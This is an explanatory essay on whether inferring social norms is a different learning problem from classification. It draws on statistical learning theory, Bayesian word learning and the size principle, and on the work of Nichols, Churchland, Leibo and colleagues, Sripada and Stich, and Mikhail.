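# Is Inferring What People Ought to Do a Different Learning Problem from Classification?

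## What classification is, and what a norm is

In norm learning, someone new to a group works out what its members may, must and must not do. In classification, a person or a machine learns from labelled examples to label new cases correctly. The two look alike because in both a learner sees some cases and has to judge others, but it is harder to say whether they are the same problem.

Suppose someone starts a new job and, on her first morning, sees five colleagues take off their shoes at the door and walk in wearing socks. Nobody comments on it. This could be an accidental habit, in which case nobody would mind if she kept her shoes on. It could be a taste, if all five happen to find socks comfortable. Or it could be a rule, in which case it would be wrong to keep her shoes on. She can predict what a sixth colleague will do without knowing which explanation is true, because all three make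 it likely that the sixth will also walk in wearing socks. But she needs to know which is true to decide whether she should take off her own shoes.

### Learning from labelled examples

Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, illustrates the textbook version of classification with pictures of animals. There is a set $X$ of instances (the pictures) and a set $Y$ of labels (cat, not cat). A hypothesis is a function $h: X \to Y$ that gives every picture a label. A fixed but unknown probability distribution generates pairs of pictures and labels. The learner receives a finite sample of these pairs, picks a hypothesis, and uses it to label new pictures from the same distribution.

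A loss function $\ell(y', y)$ sets the price of answering $y'$ when the truth is $y$. The simplest one charges 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The learner can compute the average loss on its $n$ examples,

$$\hat{L}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i),$$

but what it wants to make small is the expected loss on new cases, $L(h) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X), Y)]$, which it cannot observe.

Data alone will not close that gap. Sterkenburg stresses that the theory assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and so has to impose a restriction somewhere else. It fixes a hypothesis space, the set of candidate answers the learner can consider, and the learner only has to come close to the best candidate in that set. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses archers to explain why the set should not be too rich. If a selector gives each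 archer one trial shot and sends whoever shoots best to a competition, then with enough bad archers, one of them will probably get lucky and be chosen. Bad hypotheses can get lucky on a training sample in the same way. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011) equates a learner's bias with its choice of hypothesis space. This report uses "inductive bias" in its wider sense, to mean whatever makes a learner prefer one answer over others that fit the data equally well, including a ranking of the candidates inside the space.

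Classification can already treat some errors as worse than others, so norms don't need a different kind of learning just because errors about them do more harm. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire is then 1,500 times as costly as a false alarm, so the alarm should ring whenever the chance of fire exceeds roughly one in 1,500. In a house worth 10,000,000, the threshold drops to about one in 5,000, even though the chance of fire is the same. The newcomer is in a similar position. If she takes her shoes off needlessly, her feet get cold, but if she breaks a rule, she might lose some goodwill. She may therefore sensibly take her shoes off even if she thinks a rule is unlikely.

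The classification framework also allows for noise. In *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), training labels can be wrong, and some inputs have no single right label, such as a height of 1.80 metres when the task is to guess someone's sex. A colleague who forgets to take his shoes off makes the problem harder, but it still fits the framework. Labels also don't have to be yes or no. Seldin's wider family of supervised learning problems includes predicting a number and translating an English sentence into Danish.

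People often learn a category from less information than a classifier gets. In concept learning, the learner works out what belongs to a category, often from a few positive examples. *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears the word "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs by. The word might mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all animals, only Max, or all spotted things. Two- and three-year-olds are still remarkably good at working out what such words mean, and they seldom need anyone to tell them that a cat is not a dog. The categories also overlap. Max is a Dalmatian, a dog and an animal, so learning one word for him does not rule out the others.

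Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Modeling of Human Concept Learning*, points out that many standard classifiers cannot learn from positive examples alone, because they work by learning to tell members of a category from non-members. A learner can infer more by making an assumption about how the examples were chosen. A tight cluster suggests a narrow concept if a teacher drew the examples at random from inside the concept, but it may only reflect the learner's own choices if she picked the objects and asked about each one. Tenenbaum wrote that computers were rarely capable of learning concepts from a few positive examples, but that has changed. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) presents a model that learns concepts from a few examples and also captures how people's judgements shift as the examples grow to dozens.

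The newcomer at the office door looks more like the child than like the classifier, because she has seen only people in socks. But the child heard somebody say "dog", while nobody at the door has said "required", so it isn't obvious what the five colleagues are positive examples of.

### What makes something a norm

In its loose sense, a "norm" is whatever is usual. *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms* (Schmidt and Rakoczy, 2023) gives the example of going to the bakery on Saturday mornings. This is a descriptive regularity, a pattern in what people do, whether or not anyone thinks they should. In the narrower sense, a norm is a shared standard of what one may, must or must not do in a kind of situation. Schmidt and Rakoczy attribute four features to norms of this kind.

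A norm sets a standard by which a particular act is right or wrong. It also has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act. People subject to a norm can still break it, whereas they cannot disobey a physical force such as gravity. Normative force shows in what people expect of each other. When a colleague breaks the shoe rule, the mistake is the colleague's and not in the expectation, unlike a failed weather forecast, which was itself mistaken. Philosophers call this contrast "direction of fit". Children of two or three already seem to grasp it, since they protest when a puppet plays a game the wrong way.

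The third feature is generality. The norm of standing in line at a grocery store applies to any shopper in any store. A norm's scope is the set of people, acts and situations it applies to, and it can be as wide as humanity or as narrow as one office. The fourth feature is relativity to context. Using a hand is fine in handball but a foul in soccer, and hitting a sparring partner in a ring is fine but hitting a colleague at work is not. Generality and relativity are compatible because a norm can apply to everyone inside its context and nobody outside it. This dependence on context seems pervasive. In early research for *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a paper on what robots would need in order to handle human norms, people listed what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named were specific to the scene.

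These features distinguish a norm from a regularity or a preference. Departing from a regularity is unusual, but not in itself wrong. A preference can be as widespread as a norm without anyone demanding it of others. Many people put milk in their coffee, to take an example from *Requirements*, and don't expect the next customer to do the same, though they do expect the next customer to get in line.

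A command is a less clear case. If the manager stands at the door and says "shoes off today, the floor is wet", the newcomer has a reason to comply, but this is one person's order about one day. Schmidt and Rakoczy hold that normative force cannot be reduced to coercion or enforced obedience. But someone with authority can create a standing norm by speaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example "You may park here for one hour", which can create a permission when an official says it but only reports one when a passer-by does. So a learner has to know who is speaking before she knows what kind of evidence she has.

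Definitions of a norm differ on whether people must commonly follow it. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, an instruction is a norm only if enough members of the community follow it and demand that others do the same. Schmidt and Rakoczy's four features do not include prevalence. If prevalence is part of what a norm is, counting shoes at the door directly measures part of the norm, but if it isn't, the count is only evidence of one. Either way, a norm requires more than prevalence. *Requirements* also notes that the demand can stay strong while compliance declines.

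### Must, may and must not

What a norm assigns to an act is a deontic status: the act is permitted, forbidden or obligatory. The logic of these terms is old, with roots in medieval philosophy, and the usual presentation builds everything from obligation. Write $O(p)$ for "it is obligatory that $p$". Then

- $p$ is forbidden when $O(\neg p)$, that is, when not doing it is obligatory;
- $p$ is permitted when $\neg O(\neg p)$, that is, when not doing it is not obligatory;
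- $p$ is optional when neither $O(p)$ nor $O(\neg p)$ holds.

"Permitted" therefore covers obligatory acts as well as optional ones. If the newcomer must take off her shoes, she is also permitted to. On the traditional scheme, every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this division assumes obligations never conflict. Someone who has made two incompatible promises may doubt that assumption. Explicit codes of rules can also have gaps. For example, the legal status of storing people's search data may have been undecided before any law dealt with it.

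Given these statuses, norm learning looks like classification with three labels. The input is an act and a situation, and the output is "obligatory", "optional" or "forbidden". *Requirements* describes a graded version in which 0 means prohibited, 0.5 optional and 1 prescribed, so it can distinguish "frowned upon" from "forbidden". In Seldin's terms, the graded version would be a regression problem, which is still supervised learning.

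Labels such as "obligatory" and "forbidden" constrain each other. If taking shoes off is obligatory, then keeping them on is forbidden, so a learner who knows one status can infer the other. Also, "necessarily $p$" implies that $p$ is true, but "obligatorily $p$" implies nothing about whether anyone does it. A film of a man walking into the office in his boots would look the same whether or not he was allowed to wear them. This may be weaker evidence than it seems that learning norms differs from classification, because a film of a man riding a stolen bicycle looks just like a film of a man riding his own, and people still learn to apply the label "stolen".

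### Where the two problems could come apart

The two problems might differ in five ways, most obviously in their evidence. A classifier gets its labels with its examples. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* sorts the evidence for norms into explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the consequences of behaviour, and approval or disapproval, and all of these are patchy. People rarely state their norms, and when everyone obeys a prohibition there is usually nothing to observe. At the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the standing in line is norm-guided. An observer might guess this from how uniform the line is and from the fact that everyone in it would rather be served at once. Approval doesn't help here, because nobody gets praised for queueing. Disapproval is much more informative, but it takes a violation to produce it,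 and violations are scarce where people comply most.

The newcomer's situation also differs from the textbook setting, which assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the learner will have to judge. She has seen only people without shoes, but the case she most needs to judge is somebody keeping them on.

The hypothesis space might differ too. Her hypotheses include "everyone, always", "staff but not visitors" and "only when it rains", each combined with a status, plus the possibility that there is no rule. Inductive bias is separate, because two people could consider the same hypotheses and still favour different ones. One might suspect a rule behind any deliberate, uniform behaviour, while the other might assume it is habit until somebody objects.

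The standard of success also differs. A classifier succeeds when it makes few errors against labels that the theory takes as given. It is less clear what a norm learner should be measured against. She might aim to predict what her colleagues do, what they would say if asked, or what the norm requires, and these can differ when a rule is widely broken or misunderstood. Getting the behaviour right may not be enough either. Schmidt and Rakoczy mention a toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward on a board, which accords with the rules of chess even though the toddler isn't following them.

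Finally, the learner may use the answer differently. Someone who has learned the shoe rule takes off her own shoes, and may well object when the next newcomer doesn't. Taken alone, this looks like the weakest of the five, since the fire alarm also acts on its predictions and the loss function accounts for that.

People who say that norm learning is different could mean any of three things, in increasing order of strength:

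1. The weak claim: only the labels differ. "Forbidden" takes the place of "cat", and the learner does everything else in the same way.
2. The moderate claim: the learning algorithm is shared, but the hypothesis space is special. People come to the task with candidates about statuses, scopes and exceptions that they do not use for sorting animals.
3. The strong claim: the evidence or the standard of success differs in kind, so that a learner could do everything classification asks of it and still not have learned the norm.

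In effect, the weak claim is that there is no interesting difference. It predicts that people who learn a rule and people who learn a category from matching examples will generalise in the same way. The moderate claim predicts that they will generalise differently, and that the difference will disappear once a model has the right candidates to choose from.

The strong claim has two parts, one about evidence and one about success, and the part about evidence is less secure. It is always at risk of reducing to the moderate claim, because a modeller can treat a colleague's frown as one more input and leave the method unchanged. The part about success is harder to reduce in this way, because extra inputs do not settle what would make the label "forbidden" correct.

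## The view that norms are learned the way concepts are

A child who hears "don't!" a few times faces much the same problem as one who hears "dog" a few times. She must work out from a few examples which other acts are wrong, just as the other child must work out which other things are dogs. If a method of inference explains how children learn the word, it may also explain how they learn the rule, without a separate learning mechanism for norms.

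The philosopher Shaun Nichols has developed this view in detail. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argued that a principle from research on word learning explains why children infer narrow rules from sparse and ambiguous evidence. Rival accounts attribute this to emotion or an innate moral grammar. Nichols (2021), in *Rational rules*, used general-purpose statistical inference to explain people's expectations about new rules, their assumption that whatever no rule forbids is allowed, and their sense that some rules hold everywhere and others only locally. On his account, moral judgement itself also partly involves classification. Paladino (2023) explains in a review of the book that Nichols thinks people judge an act wrong by categorising it as a violation of a prohibition, and that mere aversion to the act can't explain the judgement.

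Nichols thinks children learn most of their rules by being told them. A parent can tell a child not to steal, whereas a rat learns to avoid the electrified corner of its cage by getting shocks. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, accepts the point but thinks it leaves out a lot. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely go through the exceptions. Children plausibly learn about white lies by seeing them go unpunished and finding that being told one doesn't hurt much. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite an analysis of parent-child conversations in which explicit moral instruction was rare and mostly took the form of "no!" or "don't!". So telling a child labels one act, and she still has to work out which other acts the label covers.

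### Why a few examples favour the narrower rule

Suppose the newcomer at the office has now heard the manager tell off three colleagues who had each walked in wearing outdoor shoes. Two rules would explain this. The narrow one forbids anyone to walk in wearing outdoor shoes. The broad one requires everyone to keep outdoor shoes off the floor, so it also forbids holding the door for a courier in boots. Anything that breaks the narrow rule also breaks the broad one. Say the narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, and the broad rule covers those 4 plus 6 more.

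Bayes' rule tells her how confident she should be in a hypothesis $h$ after seeing data $D$:

$$P(h \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(D \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, her confidence before she saw anything, and $P(D \mid h)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the data if $h$ is true. Now assume that each violation she hears about is a random draw from the cases the rule covers. If the rule covers $|h|$ kinds of case, each of them has a probability of $1/|h|$ of turning up, and a case outside the rule has a probability of zero. For $n$ independent violations that all fall inside the rule, the likelihood is

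$$P(D \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}.$$

Dividing the narrow rule's likelihood by the broad rule's gives

$$\frac{P(D \mid h_{\text{narrow}})}{P(D \mid h_{\text{broad}})} = \left(\frac{|h_{\text{broad}}|}{|h_{\text{narrow}}|}\right)^{n} = \left(\frac{10}{4}\right)^{3} \approx 15.6.$$

If she began with equal confidence in the two rules, she should now give the narrow one a probability of $15.6/16.6$, or about 0.94. After one violation it would have been 0.71, and after two 0.86. This is the size principle: when several hypotheses fit the examples, the one covering the fewest cases gains the most support, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. A single complaint about someone who waved a courier through would rule out the narrow rule, under which that complaint could not occur.

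May illustrates the intuition with dice. A friend picks a die at random from a set of dice with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but it would be quite a coincidence with the ten-sided one. By the formula above, the rolls are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

Nichols noticed that a familiar moral distinction has the same nested structure. Most people read "keep your promises" as a rule about their own promises, not as a requirement to minimise promise-breaking in general, which could mean breaking one promise to stop a friend from breaking two. Researchers call a rule act-based if it forbids people to produce an outcome, and consequence-based if it also forbids them to let the outcome happen. A person's own broken promises are a subset of all broken promises.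 So if every violation a child hears about is one that somebody committed, the size principle favours the act-based reading, and she can arrive at it without a special instinct or a lesson on doing and allowing. Nichols treats the distinction between intended and foreseen harm in the same way. Making a classmate cry to create a diversion is one case of knowingly making a classmate cry, which also includes setting off the fire alarm for some other reason and upsetting him as a side effect. Partington and colleagues apply the size principle to the question of which people a rule covers.

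This shows only that narrow readings are rational when the evidence is narrow, and May points out that many everyday rules are wide. People wrong each other with unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays, none of which is an intentional act of aggression. Nichols can accommodate such rules, since a child who hears someone blamed for forgetting a birthday has evidence for a wider rule. But the account then requires children to hear enough blame of this kind, and to hear it for breaking the right rules.

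A more serious problem is that the violations she hears about may not be a random draw. Suppose the manager notices people in shoes far more easily than people who let others in, so that nine in ten of his complaints would concern the wearer even under the broad rule. Each complaint then favours the narrow rule by a factor of only $1/0.9$. Three of them favour it by about 1.4, and her confidence should be 0.58 instead of 0.94. Parents presumably also catch children doing things more often than failing to prevent things, and a learner who ignored this would be overconfident in act-based rules. The inference is therefore only as reliable as the learner's assumptions about how people enforce rules. A word learner has to make the same kind of assumption about how a teacher picks examples, so this doesn't make norms a special case.

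In experiments, people read rules this way so readily that the size principle may not fully explain it. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants in the 2016 experiments inferred an act-based rule after seeing a single violation, in which an agent intentionally caused the outcome. In the shoe example, one violation raises a learner's probability for the narrow rule from 0.5 to only 0.71. One violation could raise it further if the broad rule covered vastly more cases than the narrow one, but nobody knows how people count cases in their heads. Participants may instead have favoured act-based rules before they saw any examples.

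### Learning what rules are usually like

If people do start with such a preference, it might be innate, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that people could also have learned it. Most rules people encounter are act-based, so someone who has learned many rules has evidence about rules in general and can use it when learning the next one. They call this kind of generalization an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In his example, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each held marbles of a single colour. They can then draw one marble from a new bag and guess the colour of the rest.

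In a toy model of how this would work for rules, a learner starts with no idea what share of rules are act-based and treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After meeting $m$ rules, $k$ of them act-based, she should give the next rule a probability of $(k+1)/(m+2)$ of being act-based. That probability is 0.8 after three act-based rules and 0.2 after three consequence-based ones. It then serves as her prior in the size-principle calculation. One violation of the shoe rule raises her probability for the narrow reading from 0.8 to 0.91, or from 0.2 to only 0.38.

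Ayars and Nichols ran three studies to see whether people's expectations shift like this. In the first, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then saw a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second, learning three consequence-based rules had a larger effect than learning one. In the third, participants saw examples of either laws that applied only to deliberate acts or laws that also applied to accidents (strict liability laws). Those who had seen the strict liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

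People's preference for act-based rules changes with evidence, which counts against a fixed constraint on what they can learn. It is weaker evidence that the preference is learned, because people could be born expecting act-based rules and still revise that expectation when the rules they encounter look different. Ayars and Nichols claim only that the preference might be learned. One way to find out whether it is innate or learned would be to test children who grew up with mostly consequence-based rules, but there may be no such children.

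It is also a little odd that three rules had any visible effect. If a participant had met 100 rules in her life and 95 were act-based, the toy model would put her at 0.94, and three consequence-based rules would lower that only to 0.91. Real participants have met far more than 100 rules. Perhaps they treated the experiment as a separate setting with its own style of rule-making, as someone who moves to a new country might suspect that its rules are generally strict. They would still be learning an overhypothesis, but about that setting rather than about rules in general.

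### Learning norms without rules

Nichols's learner ends up with a rule she could state, such as "no outdoor shoes inside". But people also know much about how to behave that they couldn't put into words. Few could say how far to stand from a stranger in conversation, though most notice when someone gets it wrong. If norm learning is concept learning, people should be able to learn norms without ever forming a rule, just as they recognise a chair without a definition of one.

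Paul Churchland (1998), in *Toward a Cognitive Neurobiology of the Moral Virtues*, argues that people learn norms the way they learn concepts. He starts with an artificial neural network that learns to tell faces from other things, male faces from female ones, and a handful of named people from each other. Each photograph produces a pattern of activity across the network's middle layer, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. At first the points are scattered without regard to these categories. A separate "teacher" program measures the network's errors, and many small adjustments to the connections reduce them. By the end of training, the space has separate regions for faces and non-faces, smaller regions for male and female faces, and a "hot spot", or prototype, for each familiar person. The network recognises a new photograph by how close its point falls to a prototype.

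Churchland proposes that moral learning builds the same kind of space. Its regions separate morally significant acts from insignificant ones, then bad acts from praiseworthy ones, and then lying from cheating, stealing and betraying. His diagram of this space is labeled "conjectural", but the idea explains several familiar things. People jump to moral conclusions because they match a partly seen situation to the nearest prototype. They feel torn when one situation activates two prototypes, as when someone wonders whether to tell a friend about a trivial but hurtful remark. Moral arguments are often attempts to move a case closer to one prototype and further from another. In a dispute about abortion, one side describes the fetus as a mindless clutch of cells and the other as a miniature person. *Moral conflict and moral reasoning* treats such exchanges as contests over which prototype the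 case resembles more, in which people seldom cite rules or deduce consequences.

Churchland also doubts that rules explain moral competence. He thinks it takes decades to acquire, whereas a person can adopt a set of rules in an afternoon. His later paper *Rules* adds that nobody can write down the rules that would turn a reader into a pianist or a chess master. Even a person who had the right moral rules could not search them all for the relevant one in the time a real situation allows.

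This is the weak claim in nearly its purest form. "Stealing" replaces a person's name, and everything else about the learning stays the same. Some evidence suggests that people can learn rules from error signals in this way. In *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'* (2025), participants made choices in a moral scenario, learned new rules from corrective feedback, and then applied them to choices without feedback. But they tended to abandon a learned rule when it conflicted with the choice that did the most good. The rules were also abstract inventions of the experimenters and would have made just as much sense outside morality. So the experiment shows that feedback can teach a rule in a moral setting, but it does not show whether participants considered it a moral rule.

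The harder question for Churchland is where the error signal comes from. A network that misnames a face can be checked against whose face it is, but a child who misjudges an act is corrected by the people around her, and they may be wrong. Churchland recognizes this, writing that children in bad social environments may learn very well but learn a "twisted" set of prototypes. These children are good classifiers by the standard of the examples they got, so calling their prototypes twisted requires another standard. Churchland looks for it in how well people's skills serve them in the wider society, and in humanity's long experience of living together. He compares this to the way science improves. He may be right, but learning norms is then no longer a matter of labelling cases as one's teachers do.

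A newer theory treats the community's reactions as the only standard for what people ought to do. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model each person as an actor with something like a large language model in her head, a network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The actor receives a description of her situation, retrieves relevant memories, and then answers three questions: What kind of situation is this? What kind of person am I? What does someone like me do here? She then does whatever she predicts she would do. Leibo and colleagues call this predictive pattern completion and present it as an alternative to theories in which people choose whatever brings them the most reward.

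In their example, a request and a prohibition work through the same mechanism. Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. She probably also eats the banana if she instead remembers that eating apples is forbidden, but the effect may be stronger, and this memory will come back to her on many other occasions when there are apples around.

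The prohibition is an explicit norm, which Alice can put into words and must recall before it can affect her. Implicit norms, such as how far to stand from someone, are stored in the network's weights through long repetition and guide her without recall. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which people under mental load stopped producing justifications for their moral judgements but made the same judgements. This fits the view that the judgements came from well-practised patterns and the reasons came afterwards, though it would also fit an innate source.

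On this theory, a widespread and conventional pattern of sanctioning makes a behaviour normative by encouraging it or discouraging the alternative. Sanctions include frowns and gossip as well as punishments. (An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), dealt separately with friends and family, among whom what is appropriate may depend on a shared history.) People sort behaviour into appropriate and inappropriate when they approve and disapprove of it, and a norm exists when enough of them sort it the same way. Learning the norm means learning how they sort. The theory therefore provides the labels that the concept-learning view most needed, ones that exist in the world before the learner arrives.

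On this theory, the newcomer to the office sees five people in socks, predicts that someone in her position would take her shoes off, and does so. She doesn't have to decide first whether she has seen a habit, a taste or a rule. The difference affects her later predictions. If she has heard the manager tell somebody off, she will expect it to happen again, and she may tell off the next person who walks in wearing boots. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers in general learn existing norms by observing sanctions.

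The theory may still require a prior grasp of norms. Leibo and colleagues describe a sanction as socially caused information $s$ that reverses which of two acts is the likelier continuation. Before it arrives, $p(a' \mid c) > p(a \mid c)$, and afterwards $p(a' \mid c, s) < p(a \mid c, s)$. But if Bob tells Alice that the apple is rotten, that is also socially caused information that would switch her to the banana, and it isn't a sanction against eating apples. Leibo and colleagues rule this case out by adding that sanctions convey approval or disapproval, and that people learn from their surroundings which signals do so. The learner therefore has to be able to tell disapproval from ordinary bad news.

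### What the learner has to start with

Critics who favour an innate moral grammar raise a similar objection against Nichols. His learner weighs an act-based rule against a consequence-based one. To do that, she must already have both candidate rules in mind, along with the concepts of an agent who causes something, an intention, and a wrong act. She can use the size principle to divide her confidence between the candidates, but not to come up with them. Nichols concedes that his theory does not explain how people acquire these concepts.

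Part of this objection applies to learning in general. The standard Bayesian account of word learning also starts with its candidate meanings already in place, and nobody takes this to show that children don't learn words by statistical inference. If the objection is that Nichols presupposes something, it would count equally against that account of word learning.

It has more force when one looks at which concepts he presupposes. The concepts of agent and intention are not especially normative. A child needs them to predict that her father is about to open the fridge, and she might well reuse them to learn norms. But it is hard to see what use she would have for the concept "wrong" outside learning norms. An empiricist could reply that she only needs a simpler concept to begin with, something like "gets people told off". Leibo and colleagues would presumably be happy with that reply. Much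 of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether someone who has only the simpler concept has understood that stealing is wrong, or merely that it is risky.

Leibo and colleagues do not settle this, because they begin with a culturally competent adult. The network in Alice's head has already absorbed a great deal of human language, which is why the word "forbidden" has the right effect on her. They say that they are agnostic about nature and nurture, and that their approach explains less about how individuals develop before they acquire a culture. Still, their model supports one empiricist point in a way that Nichols's cannot. A language model learns by predicting text, a task that is not specific to norms, so whatever grasp of "forbidden" it ends up with did not need a built-in moral concept, although the people who wrote the text already had the concept.

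Showing that people could learn a distinction by statistical inference also doesn't show that they did. Ayars and Nichols's participants could understand a law that punishes accidents, so they already had the concepts in question. Their responses show that people with those concepts reason sensibly about new rules. A nativist can accept all of this and still maintain that children's actual experience was too limited to have given them the concepts.

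All this is a problem for the weak claim. Nichols's learner uses the same arithmetic to learn rules as to learn words, but for rules she applies it to hypotheses about agents, intentions and wrongness, which is close to the moderate claim.

May points out another limit of Nichols's account, which is that the learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, and society can be wrong. American attitudes to gay people changed quickly, across age groups and religious denominations, without any authority announcing that the old rules now covered more people. May thinks a larger factor was that people found out that a daughter or a colleague was gay, couldn't reconcile their love for her with their view of other gay people, and resolved the inconsistency in their own beliefs. A learner who only estimated which acts her community condemned would have had no reason to revise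 her view until the community had already changed.

### Whether knowing a rule moves people to follow it

A theory that models rules on concepts has to explain why people who learn a rule usually end up following it, since learning what a cat is doesn't by itself make anyone want to do anything. Nichols proposes that a basic form of rule representation motivates people automatically, because they are built to follow rules in general. According to Paladino, Nichols acknowledges that this proposal goes beyond the evidence.

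It also fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his view. If representing a rule moves people to act and representing a category does not, then rules and categories have different effects once learned, even if people learn them in the same way. Leibo and colleagues avoid the problem because their actor simply does what she predicts she would do, so she needs no separate motive. But people can often predict that they will break a rule they accept, and feel bad about it in advance.

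A large set of online experiments gives Nichols some support. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tested 14,034 people and found in their baseline experiments that 55–70% followed an arbitrary rule that cost them something to follow. Fear of punishment is a poor explanation, since people complied even with no one watching. They may respect rules as such, or they may want to do what they think others expect of them. Molleman gives weight to both explanations in the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025). If expectations explain much of the compliance, the motivation comes partly from beliefs about other people and not from the rule alone.

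The 30–45% who broke the rule had presumably understood it too. Nichols can say that they felt a pull to obey but that what they would lose by obeying outweighed it. This is plausible, but it makes his claim harder to test. An anthropologist who works out a village's food taboos is a harder case for him. She can state the rules, apply them to new dishes and spot violations as well as any villager, yet still eat whatever she likes when she goes home. Nichols could reply that she represents the fact that the villagers have a rule, while they represent the rule itself. That seems a real difference, but we could not detect it from how well she sorts dishes.

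## The view that people bring special equipment to norms

An anthropologist can learn a village's food taboos and ignore them at home, but the villagers seem to have something beyond this knowledge. Sripada and Stich (2012), in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms*, attribute the difference to an innate psychological system that deals only with norms. Other researchers think the extra equipment is a moral grammar, a general human talent for doing things together, or a way of thinking that children pick up from their culture. For the comparison with classification, what the equipment does matters more than where it comes from, because equipment that only makes people care about rules would leave the learning problem unchanged.

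### A system for acquiring and enforcing norms

Sripada and Stich's system has two parts. The first acquires norms by detecting behavioural cues that a norm exists in the surrounding community, inferring what the norm requires, and passing this to the second part. It starts working early in childhood and people cannot turn it off, though it may gradually shut down after adolescence. The second part stores the norms in a database, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who don't. It makes people want to comply for its own sake, so a newcomer who had acquired the shoe rule would feel some pull to take off her shoes even in an empty office.

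Part of the case for this system is that every known society has norms, but their content varies a lot. The Semai of Malaysia forbid hitting and even insults, whereas the Yanomamö of South America prize displays of fighting bravado. Children also acquire local norms early. In a comparison of communities in Illinois and India, most of the differences in moral norms were present by age seven. An innate system that took its content from the surroundings would produce this pattern. But the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, points out that societies with similar problems of cooperation and the same general learning abilities could also have arrived at roughly similar solutions. She adds that a capacity such as reading can be important without being innate.

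The evidence about punishment is more distinctive. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, 240 people played a game in groups of four. Each player received 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project, which paid every member 0.4 units for each unit invested. If everyone invested everything, each player got 32 units, but a player who invested nothing while the others invested everything got 44. Players could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The groups changed after every round and players stayed anonymous, so nobody could profit from improving another player's behaviour. Even so, 84.3% of players punished somebody at least once in six rounds. Sripada and Stich add that children get angry at people who break rules, although adults seldom teach them to.

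Heyes accepts that people sometimes want to punish for its own sake, but she thinks economic games exaggerate how far they will go to punish, because the experimenter is always watching. In everyday settings, bystanders rarely sacrifice anything to punish a violation when they think nobody can see them. Her point applies less directly to Fehr and Gächter's players, who had themselves lost money to the people they punished. She also denies that the desire to punish must come from a system for norms, since laboratory rats, mice and hamsters will work for the chance to fight.

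Even if Sripada and Stich are right about punishment, they say least about how the first part of their model infers a norm's content, which is the step that matters most here. They doubt that children rely only on seeing punishment, because children learn some rules before they have seen anyone break them. Spoken instructions, commands and threats may also help. As a baseline, Sripada and Stich consider the "Pac-Man thesis", on which children acquire all and only the norms around them. They suspect that it is false because some norms are easier to notice, remember or accept. For instance, the rules in sixteenth-century etiquette manuals were more likely to survive into modern manners if breaking them was disgusting. Such an effect would be a sort of inductive bias, but disgust also affects which foods people remember, so it doesn't require a special way of learning norms.

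Sripada and Stich are also open to a view close to Churchland's, that people judge a new act by its similarity to remembered cases, such as stealing from a church collection plate. So people could have an innate norm system and still recognise violations the way they recognise chairs. The special part would be what happens after they recognise a violation.

### Rules that seem to outrun the child's evidence

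The legal scholar John Mikhail makes a stronger claim about the inference itself. He compares moral knowledge to knowledge of grammar. Children learn to tell which sentences are grammatical, although their parents mostly can't state the rules, and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is too thin to teach them those rules without innate help. This is the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Mikhail's moral version goes roughly as follows:

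1. People judge unfamiliar moral cases quickly and fairly consistently, often without being able to say why.
2. Only complex rules would predict these judgements.
3. Young children already make some judgements of this kind.
4. What children have seen and heard by then fits many simpler rules equally well, and nobody has told them which rules are correct.
5. Children must therefore start with something that favours the complex rules.

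Lawyers need long definitions for these rules. *Self-defence* permits someone to hit an attacker, but only with necessary and proportionate force, and not the next day. *Negligence* makes a person blameworthy for harm she neither intended nor foresaw, if a reasonable person would have taken more care. The principle of *double effect* can permit harm as a side effect of doing good while forbidding the same harm as a means. It would explain why most people accept diverting a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but object to pushing a man in front of it to save the five.

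Mikhail proposes that before applying such rules, the mind works out the structure of an event, including who did what, what caused what, and which effects were means and which were side effects. It then applies the rules to that structure. On this account, classification happens only at the last step, and a learner that saw only bodies and trolleys would have nothing useful to classify. This is a version of the moderate claim, that the hypothesis space is special. But working out causes and intentions is useful far beyond morality, so only the rules would have to be specifically moral.

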